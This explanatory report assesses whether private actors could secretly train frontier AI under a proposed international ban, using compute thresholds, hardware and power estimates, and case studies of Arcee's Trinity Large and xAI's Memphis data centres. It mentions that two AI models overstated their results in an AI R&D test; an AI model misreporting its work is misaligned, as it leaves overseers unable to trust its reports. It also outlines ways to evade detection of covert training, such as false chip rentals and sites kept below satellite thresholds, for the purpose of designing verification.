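# Companies, Wealthy Individuals and Criminal Groups as Secret Developers of Frontier AI

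## What a secret private AI developer would need

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. Developers make one by training a neural network on enormous amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips to adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs improve. Private companies do most of this work today, and do it legally.

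*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans large training runs. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction. No state has adopted the draft.

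If states adopted such a ban, it would bind companies, wealthy individuals and criminal groups as well as governments. Research on policing a ban, however, is mostly about one government trying to catch another. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explicitly assume that the cheaters are well-resourced states. No secret frontier project by a company, wealthy individual or criminal group is publicly known, so a judgement about them has to start from what training requires and who could supply it.

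### Who might try

An established AI company has the most resources. It already employs the specialists, owns or rents the chips and knows which methods work. Its motive would be commercial, but a secret model is hard to sell, so the company might have to use it internally, for research or trading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes such firms as highly competent but "generally law-abiding". Their offices, payrolls and auditors also make secrecy harder, and any of their hundreds of employees might reveal the project.

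A wealthy individual could pay for a project without persuading shareholders or lenders. Such a person might act out of conviction as easily as for profit, for example because they believe that the ban is a mistake or that somebody worse will build the AI first. They would still have to recruit skilled people, and would risk exposure each time they approached a candidate. Courts could also seize their fortune if it were large and visible.

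Criminal groups are used to hiding ownership and moving money, and some are rich. But police already watch many of them, and few AI researchers would knowingly join one. Criminal groups also have less reason to train a model. A group that wants AI for fraud or hacking can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run. Training its own makes sense only if it needs abilities that no available model offers.

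Scher adds rogue academics and poorly funded researchers, who may be motivated by ideology. If they advance at all, he expects them to do so slowly or through a new approach to AI that needs far less computing power.

### Measuring a training run

Regulators need a measure of size that they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They use FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total for a training run measures how large the run was. For the text-generating models that dominate the field, the European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives a rule of thumb:

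training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. About two of these go to making a prediction and about four to calculating how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP) to train. This rule fits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

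An investigator who knows the hardware but not the model can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Because chips differ, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP at full speed, or about 18 days at 40% of full speed.

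### Three thresholds

The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban's threshold is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a secret developer could break the ban with a model well short of the frontier. Other proposals set higher thresholds. Of those compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one would ban runs outright starting at 10^25 FLOP and two others at 10^27.

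The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's summary of *Article 52*. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine offenders up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

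California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold (DLA Piper 2025). It covers any "person" who has trained or started to train such a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish a transparency report when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test counts the revenue of firms under common control, so a billionaire could not avoid this requirement by putting the project in a new company with no sales.

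Neither California's law nor the AI Act forbids training or requires a licence for it. Private frontier training is legal today, and doing it secretly would mostly become an offence only if new laws banned it. Some of the conduct involved is already unlawful, such as hiding a model from the European Commission when the duty to notify applies, or buying chips in breach of export controls. Both laws are also stricter for developers who release their models than for those who keep them. California requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission (2025) quoted in a consultation paper, excludes models used for research before they reach the market. A developer who never meant to sell a model could try to claim that exclusion.

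### Chips, electricity, data, people and money

The table below shows the hardware a developer would need to reach each threshold in about 30 days, assuming the chips run at 40% of peak speed. The prices are scaled up from an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they exclude land and buildings.

| Training compute | Rule at this size | H100-equivalents for a 30-day run | Power | Price of the chips |
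|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the draft agreement | 1,000 | about 1 MW | about $30 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: systemic-risk duties | 10,000 | about 10 MW | about $300 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53: frontier developer duties | 100,000 | 100–130 MW | about $3 billion |

A developer that can train for longer needs less hardware. With 100 H100-equivalents, it could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten say a facility of that size fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

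**Chips.** No private actor could make its own chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the essential lithography machines. A secret developer would have to buy chips, rent them or obtain them through diversion, meaning the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. The existing stock is large enough to make this a serious worry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which can be tied to an owning company using public information. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Most of those are presumably doing ordinary commercial work, but a secret developer with 10,000 chips would hold only about one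 in every 2,000 worldwide.

**Electricity.** Large sites are hard to hide because they draw a lot of power and produce a lot of heat. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Even a 10 MW data centre needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its satellite sample and missed all four below. At 1 MW, the cooling units resemble those of a hotel or supermarket. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they call the upper end difficult. They base the 10 MW figure on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect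 more.

**Data.** A developer can collect text from the public web or generate it with existing models, and neither leaves much of a physical trace. It can also use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs. The European guidelines let developers leave out the stronger model's training when they count the new model's training compute, so the new model can fall below a threshold and still benefit from a far larger training run.

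**People.** Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. A government could monitor that many. It is harder to say how many of them a secret project would need. Scher and colleagues cite a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A small group can therefore do useful research with equipment that nobody would notice. But ideas that succeed in small tests often fail in large ones, so the group would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale. Scher and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over a substantial share of AI research, which would reduce the number of employees who could become informants.

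**Money.** According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature, companies at the 10^26 FLOP level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Among private actors, only large companies, billionaires and perhaps the richest criminal organisations could afford that. Many more could afford 10^24 FLOP. Their number also grows over time, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft agreement would restrict research largely to stop this fall in computing needs.

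### What a state can do to a private offender

Unlike a government that breaks a treaty, a private offender does not control the police, courts or borders. Officers can arrest its staff and raid its buildings, courts can freeze its assets, business partners can sue it and banks can close its accounts. It has no sovereign territory to retreat to unless a state protects it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by whether they need the suspected country's consent. Inspections of data centres and AI developers need it, but when the suspect is a company in a cooperative country, a domestic search warrant can take its place. Scher considers warrants promising because researchers leave a paper trail of their ideas and experiments. He also suggests rewards for informants and sting operations in which investigators pose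 as recruiters for a secret project or as customers looking for chips. He models the rewards on an American scheme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The threat of prison would discourage many people from trying at all. Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The remaining effort would come disproportionately from the people the law deters least, so even a fall that large would not rule out secret development.

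Research designed around states applies only partly to private developers. Scher and Thiergart consider governments willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want safeguards that make a prohibited run take, for example, more than 100 times as long. Weaker safeguards might deter a private actor with $50 million, but a system built to find national programmes might miss its smaller project. Scher and Thiergart list "less capable adversaries" as a subject for future work. Scher's later paper covers companies and rogue researchers, but billionaires and criminal groups are not among the main threats it considers.

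### The state that hosts the developer

Police powers matter only where somebody uses them, and a host state may fail to act for quite different reasons.

- **Active complicity:** the state knowingly helps or protects the developer, for instance by supplying electricity or warning of inspections.
- **Tolerance:** it knows about the project and could stop it, but chooses to leave it alone.
- **Negligence:** it fails to take reasonable steps against a project that it knew of or should have known of, without having decided to let it continue.
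- **Incapacity:** it would act, but lacks the investigators, the technical knowledge or the control over its own territory.

Articles I and IV of the draft agreement do not distinguish between these cases. Each member state must "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction, and must not permit any entity there to exceed the training limits. Scher and colleagues give two examples of actors who might cause the agreement to fail: countries outside it and covert state-backed projects inside it. Their examples do not include private projects that the host state has merely overlooked.

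The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft, has since proposed ways to deal with researchers and firms that move to countries outside the agreement. It wants member states to forbid their own people and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, and to warn researchers who relocate that they risk arrest. It also proposes technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members, which would help governments that lack the capacity to act but would not stop those that are complicit. Other governments would therefore need to know why a host had failed to act before choosing a response. This can be hard to tell from outside, because in both cases they may see only an unmonitored data centre and no arrests.

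## A thirty-person company trains a large model: Arcee's Trinity Large

In January 2026 Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with about 30 employees, released Trinity Large, a language model with 400 billion parameters. Arcee trained it legally and published the weights, so it was not a secret developer, but the project shows what a small private team can build with about $20 million. The model was large enough that the draft agreement would have banned it, had it been in force, but it was well behind the best models of its time. Arcee also relied on outsiders at almost every stage.

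### The training run

Until mid-2025 Arcee mainly adapted other companies' open-weight models for business customers. It did this with 64 H100s, its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, said in *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an Interconnects interview published when Trinity Large came out. In July 2025 Arcee released a 4.5-billion-parameter model of its own and decided to build one nearly ninety times as large within six months. Along the way it trained two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, partly to find faults while they were still cheap to fix.

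For the final run Arcee used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and 17 trillion tokens, according to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. It took 33 days, Atkins told the news site VentureBeat for *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*. Trinity Large is a "mixture of experts". Most of its parameters belong to 256 sub-networks called experts, and for each token a router picks four of them, which work alongside one that is always on. Only about 13 billion of the 400 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, so the training compute was:

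6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just over the draft agreement's limit of 10^24. The same formula gives about 2 × 10^23 for both Trinity Mini and the 4.5-billion-parameter model, and 6 × 10^22 for Trinity Nano. All three fall in the range where the draft would require approval and monitoring. A secret team that learned the way Arcee did would have to hide its practice runs as well as the final one.

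It would probably also need more hardware than the theoretical minimum. VentureBeat reported that B300s are about twice as fast as Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, so Arcee had the equivalent of roughly 4,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, about 1,200 would have been enough. Arcee seems to have achieved only about 11%, although the true figure is somewhat higher because the formula leaves out some operations. The chips were so new that some software did not fully support them, and hardware faults interrupted the work. The team also gave up faster 8-bit arithmetic when training became unstable. Even so, 4,000 H100s would draw only about 5 MW, below the 10 MW at which the satellite classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss became reliable.

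### What the $20 million covered

Press accounts disagree about what Arcee's $20 million paid for. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity-Large-Thinking* (April 2026) reports that Arcee committed the money to "a single 33-day training run". Arcee's own announcement, quoted by Interconnects, says the same sum covered the whole effort, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations, and refers to four models in six months. TechCrunch's *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch* (2026) also reports that the $20 million covered all the models. The company's account is the better evidence because it lists the expenses.

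The final run alone probably cost much less. It used about 1.6 million chip-hours (2,048 chips × 33 days × 24 hours). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, assumed that an H100 rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour when it estimated OpenAI's spending. If a B300 rents for twice as much, the run cost between $5 million and $10 million, or a quarter to a half of the total.

There are also reasons to think the finished model cost more than $20 million. The figure dates from January, when Arcee had done little post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Arcee spent two more months on post-training, using 1,152 H100s, according to *Trinity-Large-Thinking* (Atkins, 2026), published when the improved version came out in April. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, also told Interconnects that the company had committed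 65–70% of its capital to the models. Arcee had raised just under $50 million, so that share would be more than $30 million, though McQuade may have been counting commitments that went beyond the January release.

In either case, many wealthy individuals and thousands of companies could afford the sum, but it was most of the money Arcee had. The company largely stopped seeking revenue while it trained the models, because its customers needed the same 13 people who worked on the models every day.

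### How far behind the frontier it was

Training Trinity Large took about a sixteenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about a fiftieth of its estimate for GPT-5, from 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 380 times as much as Trinity Large.

The leading models of 2026 are probably larger still. Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Trinity Large. A calculation in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* gives the same number for 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. Both figures are outsiders' inferences from what is known about the companies' chips and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, though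 that would hardly change the comparison with Arcee.

The gap in test results is smaller and varies by test. The table compares the model's scores with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and with the best score among three Chinese open-weight models of the time, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi-K2.5. The scores come from *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, Arcee AI's page for the April version.

| Test | Trinity | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best Chinese model |
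|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76.3 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 83.4 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.2 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 52.3 | 53.1 | 75.7 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 96.3 | 99.8 | 96.3 |
| PinchBench (agent tasks) | 91.9 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Tau2-Airline (simulated customer service) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 |

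Trinity did best on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Atkins wrote that Arcee focused on these because it did not expect to match the best coding models with the money and time it had. Trinity came last of the five models on science questions, software repair and following exact instructions. In VentureBeat's comparison, it also scored below OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, a science test, by 76.3 to 80.1. Anyone could download gpt-oss-120b for free from the summer of 2025, so a group that only wanted help with science could have had a better model months earlier.

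By December 2026 the gap is wider. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general capabilities index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that in October the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models on those tasks. Trinity was already behind the earlier GLM-5 on most of Arcee's tests in April, so it is probably further behind the leaders than GLM-5.3 is.

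### Suppliers and other witnesses

Arcee's team of 30 shared this work with two other companies. Sirovatka and colleagues name 66 contributors in their technical report, of whom 29 worked for Arcee. Another 30 were from DatologyAI, which prepared the data, and seven were from Prime Intellect, which managed the chips. The report's first two authors are Prime Intellect employees.

Each of these suppliers would have learned a good deal about a secret project:

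- Prime Intellect knew how many chips were running and for how long. The training software was also partly its own, since Arcee used its framework for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for successful attempts.
- The data centre took the cluster offline for a few days to fix faults, so its technicians knew that a long job was under way.
- DatologyAI assembled 20 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of which it generated with other models on clusters of up to 2,048 H100s. Nobody orders that much text for a small model.
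- Nvidia, the chip maker, issued firmware updates as the new chips failed. It also knew who the customer was: NVIDIA later published an account of the project.

Investors would have had questions too, as would the customers whom Arcee turned away.

A secret developer could do without some of these suppliers, but usually with some disadvantage. It could buy chips instead of renting them, and a rich owner could build a data centre fast, as xAI did in Memphis. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the Interconnects interview, pointed out that a team could download an open dataset in place of one like DatologyAI's, although he expected it to be smaller and not quite as good. A secret developer could also rent chips under a false description. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and a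 cluster of 2,000 chips is a small part of the rest. But Arcee needed "quite a while" to find a cluster of that size, even though it had nothing to hide.

Published research was the least visible form of outside help, since no outsider can testify that a team read a paper. Arcee's researchers spent about two months reading papers and choosing among methods that other laboratories had already tried. They took much of the design for the experts from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and chose their training algorithm, Muon, partly because another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had just used it in a large model. If a ban also stopped laboratories from publishing, as the draft agreement's restrictions on research would, a later team would have only older methods to copy.

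### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the cost of experiments

DeepSeek is the usual example of a cheap frontier model. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. The company said this excluded earlier research and experiments. The report lists about 200 authors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the servers behind DeepSeek's work had cost about $1.6 billion. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the final training run was a tiny part of the total cost.

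Moonshot, with a few hundred employees, is similar. In November 2025 CNBC reported that Moonshot's model Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's researchers replied that the figure was not official and that the cost was hard to state because much of it went to research and experiments. The company has raised well over $1 billion.

| | People | Final run | Wider spending |
|---|---|---|---|
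| Arcee, Trinity Large | about 30, plus 37 named outsiders | perhaps $5–10 million | about $20 million for four models |
| DeepSeek, V3 | about 200 authors | about $5.6 million | about $1.6 billion in servers (outside estimate) |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 Thinking | a few hundred | $4.6 million (unofficial) | not published; over $1 billion raised |

The last column mixes different kinds of spending, so it can only show orders of magnitude. Even so, Arcee stands out for how little it spent beyond the final run, which it could do because DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had already paid for many of the experiments. By the same formula, DeepSeek did nearly one and a half times as much training per chip-hour as Arcee, even though its chips were older and slower, largely because of software its own engineers had written.

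The proportions are similar at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the main training of GPT-4.5 at around $200 million, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and was expected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. Budgets have grown since. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, 500 times what Arcee spent on its models. Much of that went to serving paying customers, which a secret developer would not have to do, but it would still need to run experiments.

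Arcee's failed runs show why. During the first ten days or so, training began well but broke down after about a trillion tokens. The router sent more and more tokens to a few experts, the others stopped learning, and the model stopped improving. The researchers tried several remedies one at a time, but each helped only for a while. With little time left, they made six changes at once, including a new way to balance the experts and twice as many ordinary layers without experts. This worked, but they never found out which changes were necessary.

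A richer laboratory would have tested each change separately and learned something for its next model. Arcee took a risk by applying its changes together, and admitted that it did not have "infinite retries". A secret team with the same money would have to take the same risk, and could not ask other laboratories for advice. A billionaire could pay for more attempts, but each one would keep the chips running and the staff together for longer.

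### Cheaper training and borrowed models

The strongest reason to expect more from small teams is that a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute it requires falls threefold each year. At that rate, and with the price of compute unchanged, matching a model that costs $200 million to train today would cost about $67 million after one year, $22 million after two and $7 million after three. If today's frontier models use a thousand times as much compute as Arcee did, a team with Arcee's compute would need a little over six years to match them.

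Progress can be faster. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 cut the main training compute needed for a given performance by about ten times. Three years of tenfold gains would close Arcee's gap, but there is no good reason to expect one every year. Epoch AI also finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen much faster, by between 9 and 900 times a year depending on the task. That helps a group that wants to run a model more than one that wants to train it.

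These projections assume a fixed target. The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so without a ban, a small team on a constant budget falls further behind the frontier even as its own models improve. If a ban stopped the large companies from advancing, small teams could catch up. How quickly they did so would depend on whether research into better methods stopped too.

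A secret developer might also skip most of the training by starting from an open-weight model and paying only for post-training, which can greatly improve a model. Trinity Large scored 24.4 on AIME25 and 63.3 on GPQA Diamond when Arcee released it in January after light post-training. The April version, built on the same base model, scored 96.3 and 76.3. The base model is free to download under a licence that allows almost any use, so another group could repeat the post-training without the 33-day run. However, the post-training still took Arcee more than a thousand chips, and the model's scores on science and coding suggest that post-training cannot make up for everything the base model lacks.

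Another shortcut is distillation, in which the developer sends a stronger "teacher" model many questions or tasks, discards poor answers, and trains a "student" model to reproduce the good ones. If the developer has the teacher's weights, it can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the answer alone. Arcee used stronger models to write some of the instructions for its post-training. Most of DatologyAI's synthetic text came from a different process, in which models rewrote existing web pages to make them denser or clearer.

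Distillation can save a follower much of the work of discovery, but someone must first train the teacher model. Atkins said of Arcee's own plans that getting a very good small model usually requires training a good big one and then distilling it. A secret developer that wanted to overtake the frontier could not rely on distillation alone. If it used a commercial model as the teacher, the provider might also notice millions of systematic queries, a risk the developer would avoid by running an open-weight teacher on its own chips.

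### AI systems in place of staff

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, could reduce the number of people a project needs, and so the number of possible informants. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of such agents about every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Much of Arcee's work looks suitable for agents. Its engineers adapted public training software and searched successive versions for one that ran well on the new chips. They also wrote monitoring software that raised an alarm if no training step finished within three minutes.

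Inventing better methods is harder. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to improve on existing training methods and compared their results with a recent human advance the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though their experiments cost thousands of dollars. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it. In November, Epoch AI published a separate test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee.

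This is good evidence against the idea that a handful of people with AI agents could now overtake the large companies by finding better methods. It matters less for a team that only wants to copy them. Arcee invented little and still trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and a similar team today could have agents do more of the engineering. It would still need people who can tell when a run is failing and whether an agent's report of success is true. If it used a commercial agent, the provider would have a record of its code and problems. It could avoid that by running an open-weight agent on its own chips, but the agent would be weaker and would take computing power from training.

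## A billionaire's data centre seen from outside: xAI in Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took about four months to build one of the world's largest AI data centres, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. The project was public and the AI training there was lawful. A dispute followed over whether xAI needed air-pollution permits to run the gas turbines that supplied the site's electricity. Residents, lawyers and researchers watched the site closely, so there is a good record of how fast a very rich owner can build and what outsiders can find out.

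### From a disused factory to 100,000 chips

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated record of the site, puts the start of construction at 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux factory. Local officials had already spent months in private talks with xAI. The chamber of commerce made the project public on 5 June, according to the timeline in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The Center (SELC) is a nonprofit law firm that later represented xAI's opponents, so its comments are partisan, but most of the events it lists are public and dated.

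Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 H100s were in place by 2 September. SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed before it sold shares to the public, says the work in Memphis took 122 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre on undeveloped land. xAI saved time by reusing a building and bringing in mobile generators instead of waiting for the grid. By May 2025 it was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had asked for 150 MW more, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

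xAI then added a second site nearby, Colossus 2. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for both. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, without cooling.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
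| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the two sites at almost $49 billion. Few people are rich enough to pay that, and Musk did not rely only on his own money.

SpaceX says the first group of chips at Colossus 2 took only 91 days. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the land clearing to 28 February 2025 and matches those chips to a satellite image from 19 October, nearly eight months later. SpaceX presumably started counting later in the work. The longer period would matter more to an inspector, because cleared land is often the first thing a satellite can detect.

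### Months to build, hours to break a limit

At 40% of their peak speed, the first 100,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft agreement, in about seven hours. An inspector who arrived after the chips were switched on would probably be too late to prevent a banned run, so any intervention should come during construction.

The public in Memphis had only 89 days between the announcement and the date by which Epoch AI believes the chips were in place. SELC asked the county health department for xAI's air permits on 1 August and learned that there were none. It sent a formal complaint on 26 August, a week before the 89 days ended. The department did not decide on a permit until July 2025, more than ten months after the complaint. Citizens must usually give 60 days' notice before suing over such emissions, which is half the time xAI needed to build the data centre.

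Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI training would have stronger powers than residents asking about air permits, but they would still have to notice the site, identify its owner, and obtain a warrant or the host state's consent. Any delay would let the project grow. Computing capacity at Colossus 2 quadrupled between January and June 2026, while a lawsuit over its power supply was only beginning.

### Thirty-five turbines and fifteen permits

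xAI began installing gas turbines in Memphis soon after the June 2024 announcement. SELC's August complaint, the *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), counted four large turbines and at least 14 smaller ones, with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. The health department's position was that temporary turbines did not need a permit, as the local newspaper reported in The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. Officials relied on an exemption that they said lasted 364 days.

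In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines permanently. On 9 April SELC and Southwings, a group that arranges flights for environmental campaigners, photographed the site from the air and counted 35. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. SELC then commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, which can identify running turbines by their hot exhaust stacks. The images, which SELC dates to 24 April, showed more than 30 turbines in operation.

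A thermal image shows only one moment, so it cannot prove that the same turbines were running when the mayor spoke. It is still much better evidence than his statement, because anyone can count the hot stacks. The flight also needed no permission from xAI or the county.

In June SELC gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Its lawyer Patrick Anderson said that the exemption did not exist for turbines and that xAI had exceeded the 364-day limit anyway. xAI replied that it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously, Fortune (2025) reported. On 2 July the health department granted the permit for 15 turbines. The department said that xAI had met all applicable rules and that the turbines would have equipment to reduce emissions, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper.

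SELC says xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after receiving the notice. SELC still appealed the county's decisions, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot, so it never ruled on whether the first 35 turbines had been legal. A month later the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its rules for turbines and, according to SELC, stated that even portable or temporary ones need permits.

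### The power plant across the state line

By then xAI had a larger set of turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the border from Colossus 2. Its affiliate MZX Tech had bought a former power plant there in July 2025. That month the state's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would be exempt, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year.

A satellite image from 8 September showed several turbines already in place, but SELC dates the first public sign that they were running to November, when neighbours complained about the noise. The image was useful only once someone had looked at it and recognised the turbines.

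The number of turbines rose from an initial 18 to 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that by July, Mississippi's regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. That count was more than double the number xAI had previously acknowledged, so the company's own figures were unreliable even at a famous site that was already in court.

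The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026, alleging that they had installed at least 27 turbines without permits. It asked for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Mississippi had approved a permit for 41 turbines in March, and SELC is challenging that permit separately. xAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had relied on the regulator's advice and that the law letting citizens bring such cases was unconstitutional.

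On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but held that its view did not bind the court and that the plant was not a "mobile source", according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She also found that the NAACP was entitled to sue, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. The ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

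### Estimating a data centre from its fans

Gas turbines made xAI unusually conspicuous, but a large data centre on an ordinary grid connection is also recognisable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or a factory:

- **Cooling equipment:** rows of rectangular units with fans, usually on the roof or beside the building.
- **Backup generators:** lines of diesel units along the building, which in the United States normally need an air permit that the public can read.
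- **A substation:** the equipment that connects the site to high-voltage power lines.

Satellite images also show when builders clear land and finish roofs. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough for that, but counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Deliveries and staff are weaker evidence. Trucks show that somebody is fitting out a building, but not what they carry, and a finished data centre needs few staff for its size.

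When Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it calculates the power like this:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers other computing equipment, such as the network. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 imply about 1.22 kW for each H100 and its share of the server, so:

100,000 × 1.22 kW × 1.14 ≈ 139 MW

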